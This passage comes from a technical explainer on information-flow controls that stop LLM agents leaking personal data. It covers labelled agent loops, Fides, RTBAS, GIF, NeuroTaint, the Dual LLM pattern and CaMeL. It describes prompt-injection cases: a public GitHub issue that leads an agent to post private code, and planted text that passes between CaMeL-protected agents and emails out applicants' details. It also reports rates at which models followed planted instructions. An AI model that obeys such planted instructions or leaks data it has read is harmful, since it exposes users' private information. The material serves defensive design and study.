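| A count of 40 cancellations over price | `staff`, unless the firm releases it | It comes from a staff-only column, but the group is large |
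| A count of one cancellation over price | `staff` | It may describe one known customer |

The join outputs only public company names, but which rows appear depends on private data. Filtering on a private column in a `WHERE` clause has the same effect. Snowflake's *Projection policies* warns that a query can still filter on a column it isn't allowed to display, which can disclose information about the hidden values. The label must therefore account for columns used in joins and filters as well as those in the output.

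Applied strictly, this rule would make most results unusable on the web. The analyst's query selects customers who cancelled last quarter, and the cancellation date is internal information, so even `Brandt Logistics` would become staff-only. Joins on an internal customer number would make nearly every other result staff-only too. The firm could instead apply the rule only to filters and joins on personal data, and accept that a series of company lookups may reveal who cancelled. It already takes that risk when it allows lookups by name.

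### When a count is safe to release

An outsider can't tell from a count of 40 whether Brandt Logistics is included. Labelling the count public is a declassification, a deliberate decision to release data to readers whom its label would otherwise exclude. The decision should follow a fixed rule that the model can't change.

A count of one can still identify a customer. If only one joinery firm cancelled because it was closing, people in the trade may well know that it was Tom Pell's. A narrow filter can also make a count reveal something about one customer. For example, counting the cancellations where the company is Brandt Logistics and the reason is price returns one or zero, which shows whether Brandt Logistics cancelled because of price.

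Snowflake and BigQuery can both enforce a minimum group size. In an example from Snowflake's *Aggregation policies*, a query asks for the average height of mountain peaks in each state, with a minimum of three peaks per group. New Hampshire has three peaks and gets its own row. Vermont has two and Massachusetts has one, so Snowflake averages those three together and leaves the state blank. BigQuery drops groups that are too small and counts distinct entities rather than rows, according to Google Cloud's *Restrict data access using analysis rules*. Counting entities matters for a table of support tickets, where 40 rows could all come from one customer. Snowflake also counts entities if the administrator specifies the column that identifies them.

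The `query_warehouse` code could use this test. It would count the distinct customers behind each figure and label the figure public only if that count exceeds a threshold, say ten.

A threshold on group size can still let personal data through. The alphabetically last email address in a group belongs to one person even if the group is large, so the rule must cover only functions such as counts and averages. Counts can also reveal personal data. If all ten customers in a group gave the same reason for cancelling, the count reveals the reason of anyone known to be in the group. Comparing two results can reveal one customer's reason even if each result meets the threshold. If one query counts 40 cancellations over price and another counts 39 with Brandt Logistics left out, Brandt cancelled over price. Snowflake warns that someone who makes enough queries could work out an individual row's value,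 and recommends aggregation policies mainly for partners the data's owner already trusts.

Differential privacy addresses the problem of repeated queries by adding random noise to each result. Google Cloud also removes groups with few entities, and BigQuery can set a budget for the total that all queries may reveal. In one of Google Cloud's examples, each query uses 10 units of a budget of 25.6, so BigQuery blocks the third query. Real budgets should be much smaller, since Google Cloud chose these values to suit a tiny sample table. A simple threshold is probably adequate for quarterly cancellation figures if the agent rarely sends counts outside, but an agent that publishes statistics all day needs the budget.

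### One label per result, row or field

A single label for the whole query result is the easiest to manage. The result in the running example contains email addresses, so everything in it is labelled `staff`, and the policy engine blocks the search for Brandt Logistics as well as the leak.

Labelling each row doesn't help here, because every row contains an email address. Row labels are useful when different staff may read different customers' records, for example when each regional team sees only its own region. A web request sends data to a recipient outside the company, who isn't allowed to receive any of these rows in full.

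Labelling each field lets `Brandt Logistics` be public while `m.okafor@brandt.example` stays restricted to staff. Of the three options, only this one can distinguish the useful lookup from the leak. It also takes little storage if every value in a column has the same label, because a result with 2,000 rows and four columns then needs only four labels for its 8,000 fields.

Company names that are also people's names need an exception. If the table records each customer's legal form, the code could label sole traders' names `staff` and leave other company names public.

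Field labels work only if the agent loop keeps track of the fields separately. A model that has read the whole row can put any part of it into a web address, and the address doesn't show which fields the model used.

### Free text

Column tags work least well for `cancel_reason`, because only some entries contain personal data. Snowflake's classifier doesn't support columns of long text. Even for short text, a classifier that judges the column as a whole could easily miss a few personal remarks among thousands of ordinary entries.

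The firm could run a personal data detector on each value as the warehouse returns it. Snowflake's `AI_REDACT` function removes personal data from free text. But detectors miss some personal data. Suppose 200 of 10,000 cancellation reasons contain personal details and a detector finds 95% of them. If the firm labels everything else public, the agent will be allowed to send the ten it missed to outside websites.

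Checking the results by hand gives only limited reassurance. If staff read 300 reasons cleared by the detector and find no personal data, up to about 1% of all cleared reasons could still contain some.

It therefore makes sense to label the whole column `staff` and use detectors only to add restrictions, for instance to a notes column the firm would otherwise treat as public. The analyst loses little, since a web search about Brandt Logistics doesn't need the customer's own words. If the firm wants to release reasons, it can use the group threshold again, because a reason that 40 companies gave in identical words, perhaps from a menu on the form, is very unlikely to identify anyone.

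Free text also needs an integrity label. If customers write their own reasons, `cancel_reason` is untrusted as well as confidential.

### Sending labels with the result

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets an agent list the tools on a server, call them and receive results. MCP messages have an optional field for extra information, `_meta`, and in 2026 Microsoft published a format that uses it for labels. Here is how a shortened warehouse result might look. (Microsoft's own example lists individual user IDs; `staff` stands for a group of employees.)

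```json
{
  "structuredContent": {
    "rows": [{
      "company_name": "Brandt Logistics",
      "contact_name": "Maria Okafor",
      "email": "m.okafor@brandt.example",
      "cancel_reason": "Price rise at renewal"
    }]
  },
  "_meta": {
    "com.github.ifc/labels": {
      "$.structuredContent.rows[0]": {
        "integrity": "untrusted",
        "confidentiality": ["staff"]
      },
      "$.structuredContent.rows[0].company_name": {
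        "integrity": "trusted",
        "confidentiality": "public"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The paths that begin with a dollar sign use JSONPath, a standard way of pointing to part of a JSON document. A label also applies to everything nested inside the labelled part, so the row's label covers `contact_name`, `email` and `cancel_reason`, but not the company name, which has its own label. Labels also pass up to any container without one, so the list of rows and the whole result become untrusted and staff-only.

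A container, such as a row, keeps its explicit label whatever is inside it. If the server labelled a row public and only its `email` field as `staff`, software that handled the row as a whole would treat the email address as public. Whoever writes the labels should therefore give each row the strictest label that any of its fields needs, then list the fields that can have a less strict one.

Most MCP servers don't supply labels. Microsoft has released an open-source gateway that sits between the agent and the server and adds them. For each tool, someone has to describe the structure of its results and write a short Python function that works out their labels. For `query_warehouse`, that function would do the parsing and tag lookup.

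Microsoft also suggests a cruder method that needs no such function. It assumes that anything in a tool's arguments may reappear in its result, and labels the result private if the tool requires a login and untrusted if the tool reaches the outside world. This is safe, but it labels the entire warehouse result private, so the search for Brandt Logistics fails again.

Most labels in use so far are this coarse. GitHub's server, which Microsoft helped to extend, labels each result as a whole according to whether the code repository is public or private, and Microsoft describes finer labels as future work. The format isn't yet part of the MCP standard. An agent that doesn't recognise the labels runs as before, so labelling the warehouse's results prevents no leaks until the agent loop reads and acts on the labels.

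## Tracking the labels through the agent loop

A label on a warehouse row is useful only if it follows the row's contents into the model's next tool call. In ordinary software, a taint tracker can follow a value from one variable to the next because each step copies from known places. In a language model, any word in the context window can affect any word of the output. A cautious tracker therefore treats everything the model writes as derived from everything it has read. This blocks the request that contains Maria Okafor's email address, but also the search for Brandt Logistics.

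### Combining labels

Dorothy Denning's 1976 paper *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* was the starting point for much of the later work on labels. Its model gives every piece of data in a program a security class, or label. A rule defines which classes may flow to which others, and an operation combines the classes of two inputs into a class for the result. Under a few modest assumptions the classes form a lattice, an ordering in which any two classes have a single least restrictive class above them both. A program that combines a hundred inputs therefore needs only one label for the result, and a check only has to compare that label with the destination's.

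Costa and colleagues use the same structure for agents. They write A ⊑ B if data with label A may flow to a place with label B. The join of two labels, A ⊔ B, is the least restrictive label that keeps every restriction from either one.

For confidentiality, a label can be the set of people who may read the data, and the join of two labels is then their intersection. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both. The set can shrink quickly. If 50 employees may read the support tickets, 30 may read the billing table, and 12 may read both, only those 12 may read an answer that draws on both sources. If the groups didn't overlap, nobody could read the answer, including the analyst who asked for it.

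In an example from Microsoft, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One is from Priya and previews the quarter's sales, and another is from Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet. Once the agent has read both, anything it writes has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent can't reply to Marco without asking Alex. If Priya had copied Marco in, the label would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could reply without asking.

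The simplest integrity labels are trusted and untrusted. Under these labels, trusted data may flow anywhere, and combined data is untrusted if any part of it is. A context with two thousand trusted rows and one untrusted web page is untrusted, because one planted sentence can be enough to redirect the model. A more detailed integrity label lists everyone who could have written the data. The list grows when data is combined. If one text could be by A, B or C and another by B, C or D, the combined text could contain words from any of the four.

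The two kinds of label form a pair. The join of (trusted, staff) and (untrusted, public) is (untrusted, staff), the most restrictive of the four possible pairs. Neither original pair is stricter overall, so a simple ranking from low to high security would not be enough.

### The loop with labels

Fides, the agent system that Costa and colleagues built, starts from a version of the basic loop that also tracks labels. Simplified, it looks like this:

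```
conversation = [developer's instructions, user's message]
context_label = (trusted, public)
repeat:
    reply = model(conversation, tool descriptions)
    reply_label = context_label
    add reply to conversation
    if reply is a tool call:
        give reply_label to the tool name and every argument
        if the policy engine rejects the labelled call:
            stop
        result = run the tool with the given arguments
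        result_label = join(reply_label, labels of the data the tool read)
        add result to conversation
        context_label = join(context_label, result_label)
    otherwise:
        show reply to the user and stop
```

The context label is the combined label of everything the model has read so far in the session. As a precaution, the line `reply_label = context_label` gives the model's whole output the strictest label the context requires. In the full version, anything a tool writes also gets a label, so a note the agent saves still has its label when the agent reads it back an hour later.

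The formal version stops when the policy rejects a call. In their tests, Costa and colleagues instead told the model that the policy had blocked the call, so the agent could try something else.

For the analyst's question, we assume that `fetch_url` may run without approval only if the address has the confidentiality label `public`. We also assume that the analyst manually approves the company lookup, so that we can follow the session past the first blocked call.

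| Event | Label of the new text or call | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst asks the question | trusted, public | trusted, public |
| The model proposes the query | trusted, public: allowed | trusted, public |
| The rows arrive | untrusted, staff | untrusted, staff |
| The model proposes a search for Brandt Logistics | untrusted, staff: stopped | untrusted, staff |
| The analyst approves the search and the page arrives | untrusted, staff | untrusted, staff |
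| The model proposes a search with Maria Okafor's name and email address | untrusted, staff: stopped | untrusted, staff |

The rows make the context staff-only because they contain contact details, and untrusted because customers wrote the cancellation reasons. If the reasons came from a fixed menu, the context would stay trusted until the web page arrived. The page is public on the web, but its label here is `staff` because the request for it came from a staff-only context, and the text of a page can show what somebody searched for.

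The rule stops the leak for the right reason, but the harmless search has the same label, so no rule based only on labels can block the leak and allow the search. The separate label on `company_name` doesn't help, because the loop joins it with the other labels as soon as the model reads the row.

Joins only add restrictions, so the context stays staff-only until the session ends. If the analyst next asked for the weather in Rotterdam, the policy engine would block that search too. A new session would start without the label, since its context contains none of the rows.

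The agent can still do some of the work if it changes the order of the steps. It could first query only the names of the companies that cancelled, which the firm treats as public, then look them up on the web, and query the reasons last. Every web request would happen before the agent received any staff-only data. But the agent would have to research all the companies, since it couldn't yet tell which ones had left over price. Costa and colleagues suggest giving the model information about labels and policies so that it can find such plans itself.

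This excessive spread of labels is called over-tainting, or label creep. Costa and colleagues measured how it affects task completion in AgentDojo, using GPT-4o and no attacks. Without policy checks, a basic agent completed 93% of the Slack tasks and 99% of the banking tasks. With the labelled loop and policy checks, completion fell to 20% and 38%. Completion of travel tasks didn't fall, because many travel tools may run in an untrusted context as long as no confidential data gets out. The analyst's task is more like the banking tasks, since the agent has to read something restricted before it can act.

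### What the loop guarantees

In exchange for the lost work, the firm gets a guarantee that doesn't depend on how the model behaves. Planted text or an ordinary mistake can change which call the model proposes, but not the label on the call. The precise guarantee is weaker than "nothing about the customers gets out".

The stronger property is non-interference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982. It requires that changing the secret data never changes anything an outsider can observe. If an agent with this property ran on two copies of the warehouse that differed only in staff-only data, website operators would receive the same requests in the same order from both runs.

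Costa and colleagues aim for explicit secrecy instead, which requires that the steps taken in one actual run would have sent out the same data even if the secret data had been different. Those steps define a function *g* from the stored data at the start to the stored data at the end, including anything the agent has sent out. Explicit secrecy holds if, for any two starting states *d₁* and *d₂* with the same public data, *g(d₁)* and *g(d₂)* also have the same public data. The definition doesn't cover the possibility that different secrets would have led the agent to take different steps.

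An agent that copies the contact's email address into a web address violates both explicit secrecy and non-interference, because the same copying step would send different text if the email address were different. Suppose the agent also has a tool that takes no arguments and reloads one fixed public page, and it calls this tool only when a customer left over price. The request is the same every time, so explicit secrecy holds. Non-interference fails, because the page's operator can tell whether the customer left over price by whether a request arrives. This is an implicit flow, and a rule that checks argument labels cannot catch it because the call has no arguments.

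Costa and colleagues consider non-interference too restrictive for agents because it would essentially forbid any call that outsiders can observe after any call that may read confidential data. For `fetch_url`, the labelled loop is already almost that strict. The difference between non-interference and explicit secrecy matters more in designs that keep the rows out of the model's context, because the model can then keep making web requests. TaintDroid, which tracked private data on Android phones, and web browsers also enforce only explicit secrecy. Explicit secrecy also ignores side channels such as the timing of a request.

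The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The labels are correct when data enters the loop. If a lost tag leaves the `email` column labelled `public`, the loop will faithfully track the wrong label.
- The user's messages and the developer's instructions are public, unless the firm labels them otherwise. If the analyst pastes Maria Okafor's email address into the question, the loop treats it as public and allows the search. Labelling every question `staff` would prevent this, but it would also block web searches from the start.
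- Every tool call goes through the policy engine. A tool that runs shell commands could make a web request of its own, and the policy engine would check only the command.
- The agent cannot alter the policy engine or the code that computes the labels.
- Tools preserve labels. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, give the example of one tool that may send private messages and another that returns sent messages as public data. An agent that used one after the other would strip the label from anything it sent.

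These are assumptions about ordinary software and administration, which the firm can test and audit. Nobody has to predict what the model will do.

### Hiding what the next step doesn't need

To search for Brandt Logistics, the model needs the company's name and the analyst's question, but not the email address in the same row. If the program could work out which inputs a step depends on, it could join only the labels of those inputs.

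*Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, by Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, describes a method that passes on only the labels of the inputs that influenced the model's output. As Costa and colleagues describe it, the program finds a sufficient set of inputs, and the model then rewrites its response from those inputs alone. The new response is about as useful as the original and can have a less restrictive label.

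The researchers built two versions. One puts selected inputs into the prompt, and the other uses a language model that bases its predictions partly on similar stored passages. They compared both with simply asking a model to predict the right label for its output. In an agent setting, their method did better in more than 85% of cases. But the alternative was fairly weak, and the result doesn't show how many of the firm's harmless searches would go through.

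The second draft matters for security because it is written without the email address and so cannot copy it. If the estimate of influence is wrong, the response will be poor or its label stricter than necessary, but the data stays inside. The choice of inputs can still depend on the hidden data and reveal a little about it. This is an implicit flow, which explicit secrecy permits.

The main drawback is the number of extra model calls. Zhong and colleagues calculate that even the optimised method needs 16 to 64 per response for a typical lattice of four to six levels, because the number of combinations to try doubles with each level. They also note that the method labels a single response and doesn't specify how labels should spread through later tool calls.

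RTBAS, the system that Zhong and colleagues built, covers the whole loop and replaces the search through combinations with a single screening step. Before each step by the agent:

1. A screener marks which regions of the conversation the next step depends on. A region can be a whole message or a single field.
2. The program joins the labels of the marked regions.
3. It blanks out every region whose label doesn't fit within that join.
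4. The model proposes its next step from what is left, and the step gets the joined label.
5. If the policy doesn't allow a call with that label, the program asks the user.

If each field has its own region, RTBAS should distinguish the analyst's two searches. For the company search, the screener marks `Brandt Logistics`, the program hides the contact details, and the call goes out labeled public. If the screener also marks the email address, the label becomes `staff` and the analyst has to approve the call.

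Zhong and colleagues tested two screeners. One is a second language model that reads the conversation with its regions numbered and lists the ones that matter. The other has the agent's model write a trial response, then uses a small open model to estimate how strongly each region affected that response. A neural network trained on 40 labelled test cases turns those estimates into yes-or-no answers, which were right 81% of the time on test data.

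The screener's mistakes can't put hidden data into a call, because the program blanks out the data before the model writes the call. Without that barrier, an accuracy of 81% would be alarming. If the screener wrongly leaves out an email address, the agent can't write the follow-up message, and if it wrongly includes one, the analyst gets an unnecessary question. Unnecessary questions also weaken security, because people who see too many start approving everything.

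In 629 AgentDojo attack cases, RTBAS stopped every attack that broke the policy. Under attack, the agent completed 1% to 3% fewer tasks than it did with no defence. Without attacks, it completed 10% fewer with the language-model screener and 7.4% fewer with the attention-based one. Slack tasks again did worst, with completion rates of 22% and 33%, because many of them require the agent to act on text from an outside website. In one case, RTBAS didn't track a planted instruction because it was in text that the user had written, which was labelled "trusted".

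Zhong and colleagues also wrote 37 tasks about accidental leaks in shopping, payments and flight booking. A system that asks the user about every call asked unnecessarily in 30% of these tasks. The language-model screener reduced this to 8% and the attention-based screener to 16%. Each screener failed to ask in 11% of tasks where a person would have wanted to confirm. The paper swaps the definitions of these two error rates, but its discussion makes the meaning clear. When a screener failed to ask, the agent presumably continued without the private data, because the program had hidden it, which would spoil some bookings without leaking a card number.

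Screening roughly doubled the cost and running time of a banking task, from 1.5 cents and 4.4 seconds to about 3 cents and 9 or 10 seconds. This seems worth it to get the company search back, provided the warehouse supplies field labels.

### Estimating how much data flowed

Other researchers leave the model's context unchanged and estimate afterwards which inputs affected a call. If a firm allows calls based on such an estimate, an error can let data out, so the guarantee becomes statistical.

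*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026), short for geometric information flow, measures the influence of each passage inside the model. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding. GIF estimates how much tiny random changes to one passage's embeddings would change the model's probabilities for the next token. If the probabilities would hardly change, the passage has little influence on that token.

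The exact quantity is the mutual information between the random change *U* and the next token *Y*, meaning how much someone who sees the token could learn about the change. Computing it directly is impractical for a large model, so Štorek and colleagues prove an upper bound:

```
I(U; Y)  ≤  ½ log det(I + τM)  +  o(τ)
```

Here τ is the variance of the random changes, and the matrix *M* describes how strongly a change in each direction moves the next-token probabilities. The *I* inside the determinant is the identity matrix. If no small change to the passage has any effect, *M* is zero and so is the main term of the bound. The last term is an error that shrinks faster than τ. The proof checker Lean has verified the argument.

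This could reduce over-tainting. In one example, an agent turned a user's private notes into a public Reddit comment. The comment included a neighbour's name but not the neighbour's address. GIF measured no flow from the address, while a method based on the model's attention attributed 9% of the influence to it. For the analyst's harmless search, a good measure should find a strong flow from `Brandt Logistics` and almost none from the email address beside it.

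But the theorem covers only tiny changes around one particular prompt, and replacing Maria Okafor's email address with Tom Pell's is a large change. The bound therefore doesn't limit how much of a real email address an outsider could learn from the request. The theorem also assumes the model responds smoothly near the prompt.

Estimation weakens the guarantee further. Building the whole matrix takes too much computation, so the program estimates the sum of its diagonal from random probes, and the bound holds only with a chosen probability. Getting within 10% of the true sum with 99% probability takes 402 probes per measurement, according to the paper's formula. In practice, Štorek and colleagues use the method to rank the passages by influence, which takes far fewer probes.

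They tested how well the rankings separated agent runs that broke the rules from runs that didn't, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using the 50 most influential tokens, GIF averaged 0.91 and 0.92 on two sets of prompt-injection tests but only 0.75 on AgentDAM, a set of privacy tests. Their reimplementation of RTBAS's attention method scored 0.84, 0.76 and 0.57 on the same three sets. The privacy tests are closest to the warehouse example, and 0.75 is too low to rely on GIF alone to decide which requests may leave the company. The test was also generous, because the scoring used the correct answers about which tokens were private.

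In a more practical version, GIF picks out the one to three most influential passages, and another language model uses them to decide whether to allow the call. These judges scored between 0.97 and 1.22 times as high as the same models reading the full record of the run. On AgentDojo, showing the judge one passage cut its token use by about two thirds. This is a good way to make a judge cheaper to run, but the final decision still comes from a model that can be wrong.

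GIF needs access to the model's internal calculations, which firms that rent a model don't have. Štorek and colleagues found that a small open model could stand in for one 200 times its size with almost no loss of accuracy on AgentDojo. But the theorem then applies to the small model, not to the larger one that wrote the call.

NeuroTaint, which Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Ghost in the Agent*, examines the record after the agent has finished and looks for traces of each source in the arguments of later calls. The test that needs the least computation adds a unique marker to the source text and searches for it in later calls. Other tests look for shared strings of characters and for similar meanings, including in small parts of a long document. If none of these finds a match, NeuroTaint asks a language model whether the agent would have made the same call had the source contained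 something neutral. This test can detect some implicit flows, which the labelled loop doesn't try to prevent. NeuroTaint also stores its records between sessions, so it can connect a document the agent saved on Monday to a report the agent wrote on Thursday.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios of their own, half of which contained a real flow from source to sink. It found 187 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms. Most of the misses involved text that the agent had paraphrased several times. NeuroTaint's F1 score, which combines missed flows and false alarms, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for the researchers' version of Fides.

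We can learn little about the labelled loop from this comparison. Their Fides baseline reported no flows in 4 of the 20 agent frameworks, whereas a loop that joins every label would have marked every later call. The baseline seems to have recognised only certain paths between tools. The scenarios also test whether a system can identify a flow, but the labelled loop is meant to block calls.

The share of intended flows that NeuroTaint found fell from 94% to 55% when Claude Opus 4.6 ran the agent. Cai and colleagues attribute this partly to the stronger model, which often stopped before the flow happened. The 45% that NeuroTaint did not find therefore includes flows that never occurred as well as flows it missed.

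The analyst's firm could use NeuroTaint only for auditing, because it would flag the request to `search.example` after the website had received the email address. That could still help the firm discover a breach and work out whose details were involved. But NeuroTaint's settings list sources by tool, so if `query_warehouse` were a source, it would also correctly identify the search for Brandt Logistics as a flow from the warehouse. Somebody would have to separate permitted flows like this one from the leaks.

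### The context label in GitHub Copilot CLI

Microsoft and GitHub have added the plain labelled loop to GitHub Copilot CLI, a widely used coding agent that runs in a terminal. The feature is experimental, and users can turn it on with a setting called `FIDES_IFC`. The program keeps one context label, updates it after every tool result and attaches it to every tool call. If a call breaks the policy, the user sees a dialog box.

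The experiment addresses a known attack in which an outsider posts an issue, a kind of public bug report, asking for information from a company's private code. An agent with access to both reads the issue, looks up the private code and posts the answer publicly. With labels, the context becomes untrusted when the agent reads the issue and private when it reads the private code. The policy then prevents the agent from posting publicly. An agent that works only with public code, or only with private code, can finish without interruption.

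Over-tainting is easier to tolerate here than in the analyst's case, because many coding tasks stay within one repository, whereas the analyst's task always needs both the private warehouse and the public web.

According to Microsoft's 2026 description, Copilot CLI so far enforces policies only for selected tools on GitHub's own MCP server. If the analyst's firm connected its warehouse to Copilot CLI through an MCP server of its own, the setting would not protect the customer table, even if the server labelled every field correctly.

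## Keeping personal data out of the model's context

The labelled loop blocks the search for Brandt Logistics because the model has read Maria Okafor's email address, even though the search doesn't need it. If the model never reads the address, the context stays public and the agent can keep searching. The program can keep the address from the model through variable passing, which means storing the warehouse's results in the program's own memory and giving the model only a name for each value. Masking at the warehouse also hides the address from the model, but with variable passing the agent can still put the real address into an internal report.

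### The analyst's question with variables

Suppose the program stores every field of every row as a separate variable, together with its label. For the first row, its memory holds:

| Variable | Value | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| `#row1.company_name` | Brandt Logistics | `public` |
| `#row1.contact_name` | Maria Okafor | `staff` |
| `#row1.email` | m.okafor@brandt.example | `staff` |
| `#row1.cancel_reason` | Price rise at renewal | `staff` |

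The model sees only the first column. To make this work, the firm splits the argument of `fetch_url` into a fixed address, which the model writes, and a search text, which can be a variable. It also adds a tool called `add_to_report`, which writes to a file that only staff can open. Here are three calls the model might propose:

```
fetch_url(site="https://search.example/companies", q=#row1.company_name)
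fetch_url(site="https://search.example/companies", q=#row1.email)
add_to_report(text=#row1.email)
```

Before running each call, the program looks up the variable's value and label, and the policy engine checks the label. It allows the first call because the company name is public. It blocks the second because a web request may contain only public data. It allows the third because everyone who can open the report may read staff data. If the model combined the company name and the email address in one search query, the join of their labels would be `staff`, and the policy engine would block that call.

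The model has read only the variables' names, so each argument can keep its own label, unlike in the labelled loop. The model can also write `#row1.email` in its answer to the analyst, and the program fills in the address on the analyst's screen.

The disadvantage is that the model doesn't know what the variables contain. Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if the same sequence of tool calls would solve it whatever the data contained. Looking up every company and filing the results is nearly data independent, because the steps are the same for each row. Looking up only the companies that left because of price is data dependent, because someone or something has to read each company's reason for leaving first.

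### Two models and a controller

The idea of hiding tool results in variables comes from *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023). Willison wanted to keep planted instructions away from the model that chooses the actions, but hiding the results can also keep personal data away from it.

The pattern uses two models. The main model, which Willison calls privileged, takes the user's request and can call tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Between them is a controller, an ordinary program that stores the variables and runs the calls. If the analyst asks for a summary of the cancellation reasons, the steps are:

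1. The main model asks for the reasons, and the controller stores them as `$VAR1`.
2. The main model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the actual text to the quarantined model.
3. The controller stores the summary as `$VAR2` and tells the main model only that it is ready.
4. The main model asks the controller to display `$VAR2` to the analyst.

An instruction planted in a cancellation reason might spoil the summary, but it can't trigger a tool call. The main model receives only the user's request, the variables' names and the quarantined model's choices from a fixed list. The controller can check each choice before passing it on. The main model's actions therefore can't depend on the details of the hidden text.

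The main model reads the user's message directly, so the design fails if the user pastes in an attacker's text. Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad" because it makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use.

Researchers at Google DeepMind later found a gap in the pattern. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested, and the quarantined model extracts Bob's email address from the meeting notes. Someone who can edit the notes could make the model return a different address, and the assistant would send the document there without changing its plan. The analyst's agent would have the same problem if it took a report's recipient from a notes column in the warehouse. Separating the models protects the choice of tools, but the program also has to check where each argument came from.

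### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL adds that check, as Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. The main model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted version of Python before the agent reads any data. For the analyst, the program might look like this:

```
rows = query_warehouse("SELECT company_name, email, cancel_reason FROM ...")
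for row in rows:
    page = fetch_url(site="https://search.example/companies", q=row.company_name)
    news = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise any news about this company.", page)
    add_to_report(row.company_name, row.email, row.cancel_reason, news)
```

A custom interpreter runs the program and tracks which values each new value was derived from. It attaches to each value what CaMeL calls capabilities, which *SPA* (2026) describes as records of where the data originated and who may receive it. Before every tool call, the interpreter compares the arguments' capabilities with the policy for that tool. If the program put `row.email` into the search text, the interpreter would stop the request. In Bob's case, the capabilities would show that the address came from the notes, and the interpreter could ask the user to approve it.

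The main model receives the request and the tool descriptions but none of the rows or web pages. Reading a page is easier than writing the program, so a smaller model on the company's own machines could do the quarantined work. The main model's outside provider, which receives the customer table in the basic loop, would then no longer receive it.

CaMeL still relies on the main model to translate the request faithfully, and on the tools, the interpreter and the policies. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) also assumes that the user, the main model and the tools can be trusted. A badly written program can still do the wrong thing without breaking the policies. Somebody also has to write and maintain those policies, and Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, doubts that ordinary users can manage this. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) objects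 to CaMeL's use of Python, because features such as exceptions make it hard to establish, before the program runs, how information will flow. It recommends a simpler language with bounded loops and explicit conditions.

The program can contain branches, so some data-dependent tasks become possible. The main model could write an instruction to search for a company only if the quarantined model classifies its reason as price. The interpreter would take the right branch for each row, and the main model wouldn't learn which. (The website's operator might, since the searches would cover only companies that left over price.)

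CaMeL can't handle a task whose steps are in the data. If the analyst asks the agent to carry out the instructions in a file, the main model would have to write the program without knowing what those instructions are. A request like "Follow up on anything odd in the cancellation reasons" has the same problem.

### What CaMeL costs

*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma et al., 2026) reports results for CaMeL on AgentDojo with GPT-5. An unprotected agent completed 80.1% of the tasks when there was no attack. CaMeL completed 71.0% when it could rewrite a failed program up to ten times, and 64.6% when it had one attempt. The lower figure may be closer to what a company would get, because a program that fails halfway may already have sent an email, and running a new version could send it again. The main model also needs the error message to fix the program,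 so the company must make sure the message doesn't contain values from the customer table.

Newer models seem to lose less performance under CaMeL. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested teams of agents, in which an orchestrator assigns work to specialists, on 112 multi-step professional tasks from the AssetOpsBench benchmark. Giving each agent its own CaMeL reduced task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They had to add a description of each tool's output format, because the main model writes code to read results it has never seen. Describing the format is easier with a warehouse, where the query determines the columns.

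Peters-Gill and colleagues also adapted AgentDojo for teams of agents. In their tests, CaMeL reduced the average success rate of planted instructions from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of that improvement came from older models. Without CaMeL, GPT-4.1 followed 36.1% of the planted instructions, while GPT-5.5 followed none. The researchers ran CaMeL without any rules about which data may go where, so the results show how well it prevents planted text from changing an agent's steps, but not how well it keeps email addresses out of permitted web requests.

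Every attack that still succeeded exploited a handover between agents. In one demonstration, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. A database agent retrieves the records, which contain a planted instruction, and the orchestrator includes the summary in its plain-language request to a notification agent. The notification agent's main model treats the whole request as coming from its user, so it also follows the planted instruction and emails the applicants' details to an outside address. Each agent uses CaMeL correctly, but the handover causes hidden data to be treated as a trusted instruction.

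Personal data could also be exposed this way without an attacker. If the warehouse agent includes Maria Okafor's email address in an instruction to another agent, the address loses its label and the second agent's main model can read it. Peters-Gill and colleagues fix this by sending the variables separately from the instruction and keeping each variable's record of origin. No attack succeeded against this version. It reduced task success on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

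### Hiding only what would raise the context label

CaMeL hides every tool result from the main model. Fides, the system that Costa and colleagues built, hides a value only if its label is stricter than the current context label. The analyst's session starts as trusted and public, so the model would see the first row like this:

```
{
  "company_name": "Brandt Logistics",
  "contact_name": "#query_warehouse_0.contact_name",
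  "email": "#query_warehouse_0.email",
  "cancel_reason": "#query_warehouse_0.cancel_reason"
}
```

The context label doesn't change, because all data with a stricter label is kept in variables, outside the context. The model can read the company's name, so if the name is a common one, it can add "freight" to narrow the search. CaMeL's main model would have to provide for this case when it wrote the program.

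Fides checks the labels in a result from the outermost level inward, so if a whole row is labeled `staff`, it puts the entire row, including the company name, in one variable. The warehouse's MCP labels gave each row its strictest label and listed the public fields as exceptions, so the firm would first have to convert these to separate labels for each field.

When the model needs hidden data, it can inspect a variable, which adds the value to the context and raises the context label. Alternatively, it can have a quarantined model answer a question about the variable. The answer goes into a new variable with the combined label of the question and the data. As in the labelled loop, the agent can safely read the cancellation reasons after it finishes its web searches, but any later search needs approval.

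Fides depends more on correct labels than CaMeL does in one respect. If `email` is mistakenly labeled `public`, Fides shows the address to the main model immediately, whereas CaMeL hides it until a tool call uses it. Either system would then allow the address into a web request.

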